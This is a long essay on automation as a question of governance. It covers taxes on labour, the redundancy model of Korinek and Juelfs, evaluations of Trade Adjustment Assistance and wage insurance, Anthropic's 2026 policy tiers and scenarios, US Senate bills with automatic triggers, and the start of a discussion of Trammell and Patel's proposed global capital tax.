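# Automation as a problem of governance: taxes, social insurance and ownership when machines do the work

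## What the claim says and the economics behind it

Automation is the use of machines for tasks that people did before. Most adults of working age live from wages, so each wave of automation since the Industrial Revolution has raised the question of what happens to them when a machine does the task more cheaply. The usual answers are forms of labour policy, in which governments retrain workers, create jobs, back unions in wage bargaining, or steer inventors toward machines that make workers more useful. A number of economists and policy writers think labour policy misses the larger question of how a society distributes what its machines produce. They think the outcome depends mainly on governance, meaning the laws and public institutions that determine who owns, taxes and receives the income from production. This view is at least sixty years old, and artificial intelligence (AI) has brought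 it back into discussion.

### Wages as income and as a tax base

For most of settled history, most people lived largely from what they grew and made themselves rather than from wages (Korinek and Juelfs 2022, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*). Specialisation and then the Industrial Revolution made them dependent on markets, where most of them sold their labour. From then on, output and wages grew at about the same rate. Machines did destroy jobs, and mechanised farming displaced a large part of the American workforce, but new industries and offices needed people for new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give a longer account of this history in *Project Syndicate*.

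States also came to depend on wages. Much of the modern welfare state consists of social insurance, the public schemes that replace income lost through unemployment, illness or old age. Workers and their employers fund much of it through contributions charged on pay. Wages are convenient to tax because employers can withhold the money before paying workers, whereas income from capital is far harder to determine.

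In the European Union, taxes on labour, including social contributions, brought in 51.5% of all tax revenue in 2024, compared with 26.8% from taxes on consumption and 21.6% from taxes on capital, according to the European Commission (2026). In the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, social contributions made up 25.5% of the average member's revenue in 2023 and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). Not all income tax falls on wages, but in the 29 countries that could separate the sources, OECD statisticians attributed income tax worth 6.0% of GDP to employees' earnings, out of 8.6% in total. If that proportion holds for the whole group, taxes on labour supply a little over two-fifths of revenue. Across the OECD, the tax burden on a single worker earning the average wage was 35.1% of employment costs in 2025, the highest since 2016,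 according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026).

There are signs of a small shift in income tax from earnings to capital income. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax from employees' earnings fell in 19 of the 29 countries, and in most of these the share from capital income rose. As a share of GDP, however, tax on earnings rose in 18 of the 29. The OECD reported in December 2025 that higher revenue from labour taxes had also driven the overall tax take across its members to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024.

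Few households have much to live on besides income from work. Korinek and Juelfs cite 2019 survey data showing that 47% of American families held no shares, directly or through a fund, and that the median family's net worth was about twice its annual income.

### Labour share, capital and rent on a small island

On a made-up island, 100 workers help to produce goods worth 1,000 coins a year and receive 600 coins in wages, 6 each. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is 60%. The other 400 coins, the capital share, go to the owners of capital, which in the broad sense covers machines, buildings, software and land.

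Suppose that 300 of these coins go to the owners of machines, who would stop replacing them if they earned much less. The remaining 100 go to the owner of the only harbour. Even if she received nothing, the harbour would still be there and ships would still use it. Her 100 coins are economic rent, which is income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in use. A monopolist's extra profit is another example. The government can tax away the harbour owner's rent without reducing output, but a heavy tax on machines may leave the island with fewer of them.

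The island also charges a 10% levy on wages, which raises 60 coins and supports ten sick or retired islanders at 6 coins each. When better machines arrive, output rises to 1,200 coins, total wages fall to 480, and the labour share drops to 40%. The levy now raises only 48 coins, although as many people need support as before. Output has risen by 200 coins, but workers earn 120 less. Owners of capital now receive 720 coins. A tax of one-sixth on that income would replace everything the workers lost and leave the owners with 600, which is 50% more than they had before. The machines do not determine whether the island passes such a tax. Much of the economics of the subject concerns how much the owners would cut back their investment in response.

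### The argument and its three versions

The claim about governance is easier to test as an argument with separate steps:

1. Most households live from wages, and rich states draw the largest part of their revenue from them.
2. Automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, land and companies, at least when machines take over tasks faster than new tasks for people appear.
3. Labour policy raises incomes only by way of the wage. It makes a worker more productive, finds her a job, or strengthens her hand against her employer.
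4. The less employers will pay for human work as a part of all output, the less income labour policy can distribute.
5. Taxes, transfers and ownership can reach income whatever it comes from, wages or machines.
6. So as automation proceeds, the distribution of income comes to depend on governance more than on labour policy.

Almost everything turns on how far one believes step 2, and the claim comes in three strengths accordingly.

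- *The weak version:* institutions decide who gains from automation. The same machines can leave workers richer or poorer under different laws.
- *The conditional version:* labour policy stops working if machines can replace labour in general. The condition is full automation, a state in which machines can do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people.
- *The strong version:* governance already matters more than labour policy, with AI as it is and most people still in work.

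Hardly anyone disputes the weak version. The economist Laura Tyson, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, and the political scientist John Zysman are on the other side of the main dispute because they want policy to aim at good jobs. But in *Automation, AI & Work* (2022), they too call the sharing of AI's gains a matter of societal choice. Their evidence is that Germany and the United States met the same technologies and the same global competition, yet low- and middle-paid workers fared much better in Germany. They credit collective bargaining, works councils, training and a minimum wage, along with generous social insurance. Most of these are labour policies, so the German case supports the weak version and, if anything, counts against the strong one.

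The conditional version is only about what would follow from full automation, so it could be true even if full automation never arrives. The strong version compares two sets of existing policies. Establishing it would require showing that measures such as retraining achieve little today and that taxes, transfers or public ownership achieve more.

### From Meade to "Who owns the robots?"

The British economist James Meade advised the Labour government of 1945–50 and later won a Nobel prize, according to openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*. In his Stockholm lectures, *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) started from the fact that a wage is both a price, which shows employers whether labour is scarce or plentiful, and somebody's income. The level that suits one purpose may be terrible for the other.

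Meade's example was Mauritius, an island of sugar estates. The elimination of malaria in 1946–47 had cut the death rate from about 44 to 14 per thousand, and the workforce was on course to grow by half in fifteen years. The island needed a low wage to employ so many people efficiently, so that estates would weed by hand instead of importing herbicide, and dockers would carry sugar in bags instead of being replaced by automatic loading. Unions instead pushed the sugar wage up by about 45% between 1956 and 1959, while the cost of living did not change. That moved income from rich estate owners to poor workers, but it also made additional workers more expensive to hire. Meade then considered the extreme case, in which labour is so plentiful that one more worker adds nothing to output. The efficient wage is then zero, and all national income goes to the owners of property.

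Meade thought that automation would make the same problem increasingly important in rich countries, where machines rather than births would make labour plentiful. One remedy is to let wages fall and redistribute through income tax. A passage from the book in the blog post *Meade on property* (2018) explains why he did not want to rely on that alone. The tax rates would have to be so steep that they discouraged work, saving, innovation and risk-taking, and property would remain as unequal as before. He preferred to change who owns property. The chapter *Property owning democracy* describes a hypothetical automated economy in which every citizen holds a moderate amount of property, pooled through insurance companies and similar institutions, and draws a large part of her income from it. He also wanted more property in social ownership. As evidence that such changes were feasible, he pointed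 out that Sweden already taxed capital gains, personal wealth, gifts and bequests, all at progressive rates.

The United States was meanwhile going through what the historian McGee, in *Confronting Automation*, describes as an "automation panic" over computer-directed machines. In 1964 a group of activists and academics called the Ad Hoc Committee sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, which called for a guaranteed income. The White House replied that the President had asked Congress for a commission on technological change. Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in 1966. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote at the time that the report put particular emphasis on using government spending and tax policy to keep demand high enough for full employment.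 Such policies would let people continue to get their income through wages. But the commission also recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families. Like Meade, it wanted people to have a second source of income besides wages, though it proposed a public payment, whereas he chiefly proposed property.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, returned to Meade's question half a century later in *Managing automation* (2017). It expected employers to redeploy labour over decades, without mass unemployment, and called for faster automation, which it thought could add 10% to British GDP by 2030. It worried about distribution. Jobs that machines could technically take over accounted for £290 billion a year in wages, and low-paid jobs were five times as exposed as high-paid ones. Even if no wage fell, a faster rise in the return to capital would widen inequality,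 because the richest tenth of households owned an estimated 77% of shares. IPPR proposed a Citizens' Wealth Fund, which would hold assets for the public and pay everyone a dividend, along with employee ownership trusts and compulsory profit-sharing in larger firms. It also proposed a retraining allowance and a skills levy. IPPR accepted the weak version of the claim and saw no need to choose between governance and labour policy.

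### Korinek and Juelfs, step by step

Korinek and Juelfs give the fullest argument for the conditional version. They write output as F(ℓ, m), where ℓ is the amount of labour and m the amount of machines, and raise three concerns in order of increasing severity.

The mildest case is labour-saving progress, meaning technology that reduces the demand for labour at given prices. If just as many people still want work, wages fall even as total output rises. Many less-educated Americans have already seen their real wages stagnate or fall in recent decades, and research that Korinek and Juelfs cite attributes most of the decline to automation.

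Next comes perfect substitutability. For any amount of labour there is some additional quantity of machines, Δm, that could produce at least as much with nobody working:

F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

This is a statement about engineering. The machines might cost a thousand times what the workers do, and then no firm would buy them.

The most severe concern, economic redundancy, adds a condition about cost. If c₀ is the cost of keeping a worker alive and one unit of machines costs one unit of money, labour ℓ is redundant when the machines that replace it, Δm, cost less than the workers' subsistence, that is, when Δm < c₀ℓ. No employer will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same job, so the cost of machines puts a ceiling on pay. In the past, workers who hit the ceiling moved to jobs that only people could do. Under perfect substitutability there are no such jobs, so the ceiling falls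 everywhere as machines get cheaper. If their cost halves every two years, the time until redundancy is 2 × log₂(cₘ/c₀) years, where cₘ is the starting cost of replacing one unit of labour in its most expensive use. A fall from a billion dollars to a thousand takes about 40 years. This estimate depends on steady halving, but it shows why a very high starting cost gives less protection than one might expect.

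Wages can fall below subsistence even if machines are not perfect substitutes for workers. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which someone must switch on the machines every morning. Human labour is essential there, but a second worker adds almost nothing, so the market wage still collapses.

Economists often accuse pessimists about automation of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Korinek and Juelfs agree that it is a fallacy, but they are concerned about pay, because there may be any number of jobs and none that pays enough to live on. Others appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if its partner is better at producing everything. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory takes a country's workers as given and does not address whether they earn enough to support themselves.

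The objection they take most seriously concerns what they call nostalgic jobs, such as priest or judge, in which customers want a human being for the sake of it. For these jobs to hold up wages, people must be able to tell the human from the machine, must keep preferring the human even when the machine has the better record, and must have the money to pay. The last requirement is a problem for the hope that human services will make redistribution unnecessary. If nearly all income goes to a few owners, demand for human priests and teachers depends on what those few choose to buy. Whether wages survive would then depend partly on governance.

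The second half of the paper is about who should work and who should receive what. A person consumes c = wℓ + T, where w is what she can earn by working full time, ℓ is the fraction of that time she works, and T is her other income, such as dividends or benefits. She needs at least c₀ to survive, so if w + T is less than c₀, she cannot survive even by working full time. Labour policy affects w, while governance affects T. As w approaches zero, T alone has to cover c₀, which is the conditional version of the claim.

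Korinek and Juelfs also derive when a person should stop working. Once T covers subsistence, she is better off not working if w is below v′(1)/u′(T − c₀), the value of the first bit of leisure she would give up divided by the value of a little more consumption. A planner who cared equally about everyone would therefore phase out work as machines improved, beginning with the least productive workers. Many welfare systems do the reverse and make low-productivity people work for their benefits. The result needs qualifying where people get meaning or company from a job, or where their work benefits others, and the paper allows for public support for work in such cases.

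In theory people could buy insurance against technological change and reach the same result without a state. No such insurance exists, so Korinek and Juelfs turn to public institutions. As long as labour earns a substantial part of income, they favour benefits for those most in need, without work conditions, and steering technology in directions that favour labour. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, would be a poor substitute at present, because paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all federal revenue in 2022. They would start one at a modest level and tie it to the part of national income that does not come from labour, so that it grew if labour's share fell. Taxes would shift toward land, pollution and the windfalls of those who gain from the new technology. The paper thus supports the conditional version of the claim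 but not the strong one. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs judged AI to be nowhere near able to do all human work. AI has since taken on much more cognitive work, so the condition is closer to being met but still isn't.

### Steering technology, and the replies

Acemoglu and Restrepo share much of this diagnosis. They argue that automation always cuts labour's share, and that wages kept rising in the past because other technologies created new tasks at which people were better than machines. Over the last three decades too few such tasks have appeared. They don't think AI makes this shortage inevitable. Software that follows each pupil's progress could let teachers fit lessons to the child, similar tools could let nurses and technicians do more for patients, and augmented reality could create new work in precision manufacturing.

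Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that markets will not supply enough AI tools that create new tasks for people, because investment follows whichever approach is already ahead, and the few large companies that pay for most AI research have business models built around automation. Governments make the problem worse by taxing labour while giving tax breaks for equipment, so firms automate even where the machine is barely more productive than the person. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that policy should redirect AI toward creating new tasks for people.

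Tyson and Zysman expect enough jobs but too few good ones, meaning jobs with middle-class pay, safe conditions, legal protection and prospects. They propose lifelong training with help in changing jobs, social protection for platform workers such as drivers, and higher incomes for the low-paid through minimum wages, tax credits and basic income supplements. The tax credits and supplements are transfers, so even this programme is not purely labour policy. Tyson and Zysman deliberately considered only the coming decade and narrow AI, and their list of things AI could not do, which included reasoning and judgement, is now outdated. Their comparisons between countries are based on what happened and deserve more weight than their forecast of which occupations are safe.

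The economist Daniel Susskind objected to the steering proposal in a reply to Acemoglu in *Boston Review*. Acemoglu had dismissed the idea of building shared prosperity mainly on redistribution as "a fantasy". But redistribution would have to be the main mechanism only if most people had no work, which Acemoglu does not expect. Susskind asks about a likelier world in which 15 or 20% of people have none. He borrows Acemoglu's analogy with climate change, where governments try to cut emissions and also prepare for higher temperatures. Steering technology corresponds to cutting emissions. Acemoglu admits that steering would be very difficult but has no plan in case it fails. Susskind sees two possible plans, which are for the state to guarantee jobs if people need them for a sense of purpose, or to give some people an income without a job if they can find purpose elsewhere. The job guarantee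 is labour policy, so his point is mainly about preparation and does not by itself favour governance.

In *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers* (2023), the economics blogger Noah Smith makes a more basic objection, that nobody knows which technologies will help workers. An economist in 1870 who knew every coming invention, from electricity to the car, could have named the trades each would ruin, but not whether it would raise or lower wages overall. Models do not help, because their predictions depend on numbers that no one can estimate for a technology that does not yet exist. Smith's modern example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. By 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of them, though Hinton had allowed that his prediction might take ten years to come true, and three of those years remained when Smith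 wrote. On this view, a panel that picked technologies would hand out rewards and penalties more or less at random.

This objection seems right about panels, but it is weaker against the tax part of the steering proposal. If the law makes a worker more expensive than a machine that does the job equally well, a legislature can remove the difference without making predictions about particular inventions.

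Smith does support some labour policies. He wants strong unions, and he notes that German unions, which have seats on company boards, tend to support automation. He also wants simple cash benefits that a government could scale up quickly, and a tax on profits whose rate rises automatically when labour's share of income falls too low. The tax resembles the basic income that Korinek and Juelfs would tie to non-labour income, although their proposal came from a model of full automation and his from doubt about all forecasts. Such a rule costs little while wages keep their share of income, and if that share falls, it provides money without anyone having had to predict which machines would be responsible.

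## Help for displaced workers: Trade Adjustment Assistance and the 2026 plans for AI layoffs

Displaced workers are people whose jobs have disappeared for good. From 1962 to 2022, the US federal government ran Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which retrained and supported workers displaced by foreign competition. Officials, members of Congress and AI companies have since pointed to TAA as a model for helping people who lose their jobs to AI. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, Leibenluft (2026) complains that they often do so without much thought about what went wrong with it.

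### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

President Kennedy proposed TAA when he was trying to lower tariffs. He expected the country to gain from trade, and he thought the workers hurt by it should not have to bear the whole loss. Much the same reasoning now appears in plans for AI layoffs, with higher productivity in place of cheaper imports.

Three or more workers, their employer, their union or a state career centre could petition the Department of Labor for help within a year of the layoff. An investigator then decided whether imports, or a move of production abroad, had caused the job losses. From 2002, workers at the affected firms' suppliers and customers could qualify too. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that plant within a three-year window could claim help.

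The government paid for up to three years of training. Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage and in most states ends after 26 weeks, but the government extended it for as long as the worker stayed in training. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, puts the typical cost at $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year for the extended benefits. Most trainees took vocational courses, and some aircraft workers became air-conditioning mechanics or medical assistants.

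The programme always depended on politics. In the first six years officials received 26 petitions and approved none, because Congress had written strict rules and the tariff commission interpreted them even more strictly. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. In 2009 Congress opened the programme to service workers and made it more generous. But support for TAA had always been part of a bargain over trade deals, and as that bargain broke down, Congress failed to renew the programme in 2022. Since then it has served only workers who already had approval. The second Trump administration has proposed ending it.

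TAA, which unions called "burial insurance", also missed most of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft cites an estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

### What the training achieved

For decades most evaluators thought TAA did little even for the people it reached. The best-known negative result came in 2012, when the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers who had not joined and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. After four years participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but this did not make up for the time they had spent out of work in training. The researchers warned that many participants had finished their courses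 during the Great Recession, and that the two groups might have differed in ways the data did not show.

Hyman got around the second problem by using differences between the investigators who decided petitions. The Department of Labor assigned petitions mainly according to which investigators had time, and some investigators approved far more than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their skills or prospects. For each case, Hyman measured leniency as the share of the investigator's other petitions that were approved. An investigator whose rate was 10 percentage points higher was about 6 percentage points more likely to approve a given petition. Hyman then used census records to follow about 300,000 workers for up to ten years.

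Workers who took the help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers without it. Roughly two-thirds of the gain came from more time in work and one-third from higher pay. In areas of high unemployment, they were 28 percentage points more likely to have changed industry and 20 points more likely to have moved to another local labour market.

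The yearly advantage shrank, however, and was gone by the tenth year except in states with longer training courses. This suggested to Hyman that short courses taught skills that employers soon stopped wanting. He estimated the return to society at between 0% and 9.1% a year, depending on how much one assumes the taxes that fund the programme harm the economy. His estimates are most informative about borderline petitions, where the outcome depended on which investigator was assigned, and he left open whether they would hold for automation.

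Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes a stricter test of the federal government's general job-training programmes, a randomised trial in 28 areas of the country. For 15 months, one group of job seekers could get everything the programmes offered, including training at the programmes' expense. A second group could get one-to-one help from staff but not the funded training, and a third could get only the basic services open to anybody. More than 34,000 people took part, according to Mathematica's *New study finds positive impacts of staff assistance*.

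Help from staff worked, but in its 2018 summary of the findings, the U.S. Department of Labor called the evidence on training inconclusive and said it pointed to no benefit within 30 months. One difficulty was that people could still train with money from elsewhere, and the groups enrolled at similar rates. Thirty months is also a short follow-up. Hyman's trainees earned less than other workers for the first two years, so a trial that stopped at 30 months would have captured most of their losses and little of their gains. The programmes also had a small budget of $1.8 billion a year for about 7 million people, or roughly $260 each.

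These studies offer some evidence that retraining helps displaced workers. The evidence is strongest for long courses whose participants were tracked for a long time, and for workers who could move to an industry or region that was hiring.

### Wage insurance

Older workers have less time to earn back the cost of retraining, so TAA offered them wage insurance as an alternative. It replaced part of the lost pay when a displaced worker took a lower-paid job. For most of the period after 2009, it covered up to half the loss for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Payments were limited to two years and $10,000 in total.

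Take a 52-year-old who earned $60,000, loses her job and finds another at $40,000. With w₀ for the old wage and w for the new one, her pay including the subsidy is

w + ½(w₀ − w) = 40,000 + ½ × 20,000 = $50,000 a year.

At that rate she reaches the $10,000 limit after one year, and from then on she lives on $40,000 a year. Over two years her old job would have paid $120,000, while the new one pays $80,000. The insurance adds $10,000, which covers a quarter of her $40,000 loss.

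The payment is meant to give her a reason to look harder for work and accept an offer sooner. A $40,000 offer that she might have refused is now worth $50,000 for the first year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested whether people respond this way by comparing workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Rules for disability benefits also change at 50, which could push older workers out of employment. To remove this effect, they subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose TAA petitions had failed. Their data covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

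Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, though the difference disappeared after four. Not counting the insurance payments, they earned over $18,000 more in those four years than similar workers just under the age limit, who earned $68,630 on average. Most of the gain came from returning to work about three months earlier. Hyman and colleagues calculate that the extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits exceeded the cost of the scheme. They found no sign that it moved people into growing industries, as its supporters had hoped it would.

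This result is strong, but it comes from a small scheme. Little more than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, and fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible. Employers did not know which applicants had the insurance, but if every displaced worker had it, firms might offer lower wages, and some subsidised workers would take jobs that others would have got. Evaluations in Canada and Germany found weaker effects, although few workers there took part. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same group, used data from Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may do about equally well in the long run.

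### What AI has done to jobs so far

AI had not caused widespread job losses by October 2026, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). Experts quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) thought the biggest change might be in the tasks people do at work. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, describes the pace and size of future job losses as uncertain.

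The main sign of harm is among people at the start of their careers. In its Economic Policy Framework, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, cites two studies, one of them its own, as evidence that entry-level employment has grown more slowly in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Slower growth is a milder finding than falling employment, and the framework cites no measured fall in wages. But none of the programmes described so far suits these workers well, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job. She cannot file a petition or insure a previous wage, and she usually has no claim to unemployment benefits.

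It is also hard to tell which layoffs AI has caused. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists six bipartisan bills, which mainly aim to collect better data and fund training. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. TAA's investigators had a similar problem. Although they could demand confidential company records, they disagreed so often about whether trade was to blame that Hyman could use their disagreements as an experiment. Leibenluft concludes that most help should go to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. That would also avoid giving a well-paid professional replaced by AI more help than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

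The only evidence about the next few years comes from models. In September 2026 Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* set out three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. In the modest one, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In the substantial one, it can do half of all knowledge work, though people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme one, it does nearly all knowledge work on its own. The first two columns of figures below are Anthropic's, and the other two are calculated by multiplication.

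| Scenario for 2030 | Output | Labour share | Income of workers | Income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in every scenario, so nearly all the additional output goes to the owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, pay falls by more than 10% in knowledge work but rises in other occupations, and unemployment exceeds the level of a typical recession.

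These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model leaves out government policy, recessions and highly capable robots, and it does not follow individual workers. Some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible. Anton Korinek, who argued with Juelfs for the conditional version of the claim, is one of the model's authors.

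### Anthropic's three tiers

The framework, published in June 2026, sorts policies by how bad unemployment gets. Before any of these policies, Anthropic wants better statistics on the use of AI, a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble, and new computer systems for unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many states' systems could not handle the number of claims and took months to pay emergency benefits.

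*About 5% unemployment.* The headline rate looks normal, but workers are changing jobs faster than usual. The main proposal is to extend the investment accounts that the federal government has begun to open for newborn children, until every working-age adult has one. Holders could draw on the money to retrain or relocate. Anthropic admits that such accounts grow too slowly to help with layoffs that come soon. The other tools are mostly labour policy:

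- wage insurance, for which Anthropic cites the American results as well as the weaker ones from Canada and Germany
- grants for training tied to particular employers and industries, which has raised incomes more reliably than general government retraining
- easier entry to licensed occupations, since about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate
- tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI, although such credits can keep unproductive firms alive
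- online systems that match people to jobs, which have had modest effects in trials.

In Anthropic's plan for unemployment of about 10%, unemployment insurance would become the main tool, with extensions that start automatically and on the same terms in every state. Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer benefits did little to stop people from looking for work. Workers in the hardest-hit industries would get longer income support and subsidised retraining. People who had used up their benefits, or had searched for a first job without success, would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to make firms replace workers more slowly.

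If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the framework would shift from temporary help to lasting income for a large part of the workforce. Unemployment benefits would last longer and move toward a common amount, because it is hard to justify paying people according to a wage they last earned years ago. The framework would also put public money into work such as teaching and care, where staff are already short. Anthropic lists possible ways to raise money, including higher taxes on capital gains, taxes on consumption and levies on AI use, and ways to distribute it, such as a basic income, a public fund with stakes in AI, and shares for workers. It says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" from either list.

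The tiers thus move from labour policy to governance as unemployment rises. Anthropic writes that retraining, job matching and help with moving may fail to restore full employment if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy. The framework also warns that some of the early tools could do harm in such an economy by tying income more tightly to jobs.

Anthropic has an obvious interest here, since it sells the technology. The framework lists taxes on AI only in the last tier, as candidates for research, while the first tier includes tax credits for firms that adopt AI, some of which are Anthropic's customers. The first tier would also let the new accounts hold stakes in AI companies, whereas existing accounts can hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The change would share the gains more widely, but it would also create new buyers for AI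 shares and give millions of voters a reason to want those shares to rise. The company says it is willing to pay its fair share, and it has committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme. It would accept limits on the pace of displacement if they bound its competitors too. Independent research supports most of the individual tools. The timing deserves more suspicion, because the framework proposes new taxes on AI companies only after unemployment has passed every earlier peak.

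### Automatic triggers and what they miss

In February 2026 Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, told reporters about two bills he was preparing, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). One would tax the revenues of AI companies to pay for subsidised public jobs and for retraining that comes with a living stipend and health benefits. The other would set off "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Regulators and the managers of federal grants and loans would then have to prioritise employment in their decisions. It is unclear whether Schatz has introduced either bill.

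Other Democrats did introduce bills that autumn. In September Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers and job seekers, with contributions from the companies that benefit most from AI (Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). On 23 October Senator Ron Wyden presented an unemployment insurance bill and a proposal for contributions from data centres (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The bill would set national minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers, and let benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%.

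Schatz's threshold is much lower than Wyden's, but meeting it would give any one person less assurance of help. Under Wyden's bill, an unemployed worker would know how many more weeks of benefits she could expect. Schatz's trigger would change officials' priorities, and any benefit to her would depend on what they did.

The argument for triggers is that legislatures act late. The United States has had an automatic extension of unemployment benefits since 1970, but it can start late and at different times in different states, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. Help that Congress must renew every few years can also lapse, as TAA did. A trigger lets politicians agree on the help before they know who will need it, and it costs little while few people are out of work.

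Schatz's response depends on the unemployment rate, which can miss job losses. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one, and they divide that count by everyone who is either working or looking. Suppose 950 people have jobs and 50 are looking, which gives a rate of 5%. Then 30 of the 950 lose their jobs. If all 30 look for work, the rate rises to 8% and Schatz's response begins after two quarters. If all 30 give up looking, 50 people are unemployed out of 970, so the rate is 5.2% and the response doesn't begin, even though the same number of jobs has gone.

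The unemployment rate does not reflect falling pay. If 950 people in a labor force of 1,000 keep their jobs but all take a 10% pay cut, the rate stays at 5%. When Anthropic surveyed more than 10,000 Americans in August, the typical answers implied an economy close to its "substantial" scenario, with unemployment of around 5%. In that scenario, capital's share of income rises by 3.9 percentage points, or about $1.4 trillion a year, but neither Schatz's trigger nor Wyden's would activate.

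Anthropic acknowledges the problem and recommends also watching figures such as wages, underemployment, the size of the workforce and labour's share of income. But it keeps unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and statisticians measure it regularly. A second trigger based on labour's share, like the one in Noah Smith's proposed profits tax, would respond to the pay cut in the example above.

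The two-quarter waiting period is also a problem because it lasts 26 weeks, as long as ordinary unemployment benefits in most states. Someone who lost her job just as unemployment passed 5.5% would receive her last payment when Schatz's response began.

### When there is no job to move to

Job search assistance is the first form of help to stop working as jobs disappear, because it can only fill existing vacancies. It worked in the federal trial, but employers were hiring then, even if slowly. If ten people apply for each job, better advice mostly changes who gets the job, not how many people find work.

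Retraining can work for longer, but only if workers can move into an occupation that AI has not reached and will not reach before the training has paid off. TAA's trainees had to recover about $10,000 in lost earnings, and the advantage from short courses had worn off within ten years. Many of those in the worst-hit places got ahead by leaving their industry or region. AI may affect many industries and regions at once, which would leave fewer places to go. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, though, demand for electricians and nurses rises as knowledge work shrinks. Retraining would be more useful in that scenario than it is today, provided that displaced office workers could and would do those jobs, but it would fail if machines could do the manual work too.

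Wage insurance pays nothing until the worker finds a job. In the Canadian trial, participants had 26 weeks to find full-time work, and the evaluators concluded that the main obstacle was that many of them couldn't. The American scheme allowed more time, but its two-year limit started no later than when unemployment benefits ran out, so a worker who searched for three years would have received nothing. Payments were also capped. If the woman who once earned $60,000 could find only a $10,000 job, the scheme would pay half the gap, or $25,000 a year, and she would reach the cap in less than five months. Anthropic's last tier would raise the cap and extend the time, but she would still have to find a job before receiving anything.

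A tax credit for keeping staff no longer gives employers a financial reason to keep a worker when the worker's cost exceeds the machine's by more than the credit. If machines keep getting cheaper, the credit has to keep growing until the government is in effect paying the whole wage.

Unemployment insurance supports people who have lost a job until they find another, and it assumes they will find one soon. Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits would support people through a recession, but they would not be enough for someone whose occupation had disappeared, and they would not help a graduate who had never had a job. Anthropic's proposal for the worst case, a common payment that no longer depends on past wages, would reach both of them, though it would no longer be insurance against losing a job.

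## Trammell and Patel's case for a worldwide tax on capital

A state that pays an income to people with no prospect of a job must fund it from something other than their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) propose a highly progressive global tax on capital. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford and at Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster. They argue that once machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital, and the largest fortunes will keep growing faster than the rest. The tax would then, they say, be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

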